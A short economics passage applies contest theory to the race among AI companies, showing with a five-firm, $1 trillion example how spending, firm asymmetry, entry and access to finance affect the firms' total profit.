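The theory of very large contests is a poor guide to a race with so few serious competitors. Suppose five equal firms compete for $1 trillion under the simplest contest rule. Each spends $160 billion, and together they keep $200 billion. If one firm's spending were twice as effective as the others', the five would keep about $358 billion, with $309 billion going to the strongest. Adding a sixth firm like the four weaker ones would reduce the total only to about $339 billion.

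Access to finance may affect firms' total profit more than the number of firms does. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* argues that, under a wide range of assumptions, AI companies invest as much as they can afford, and that the investment does not pay off for most of them. In the example with five equal firms, if each could raise only $100 billion, they would all spend it and together keep half of the prize. If they could then borrow as much as they wanted, their total profit would fall from $500 billion to $200 billion. A sixth equal firm would reduce it by only another $33 billion.
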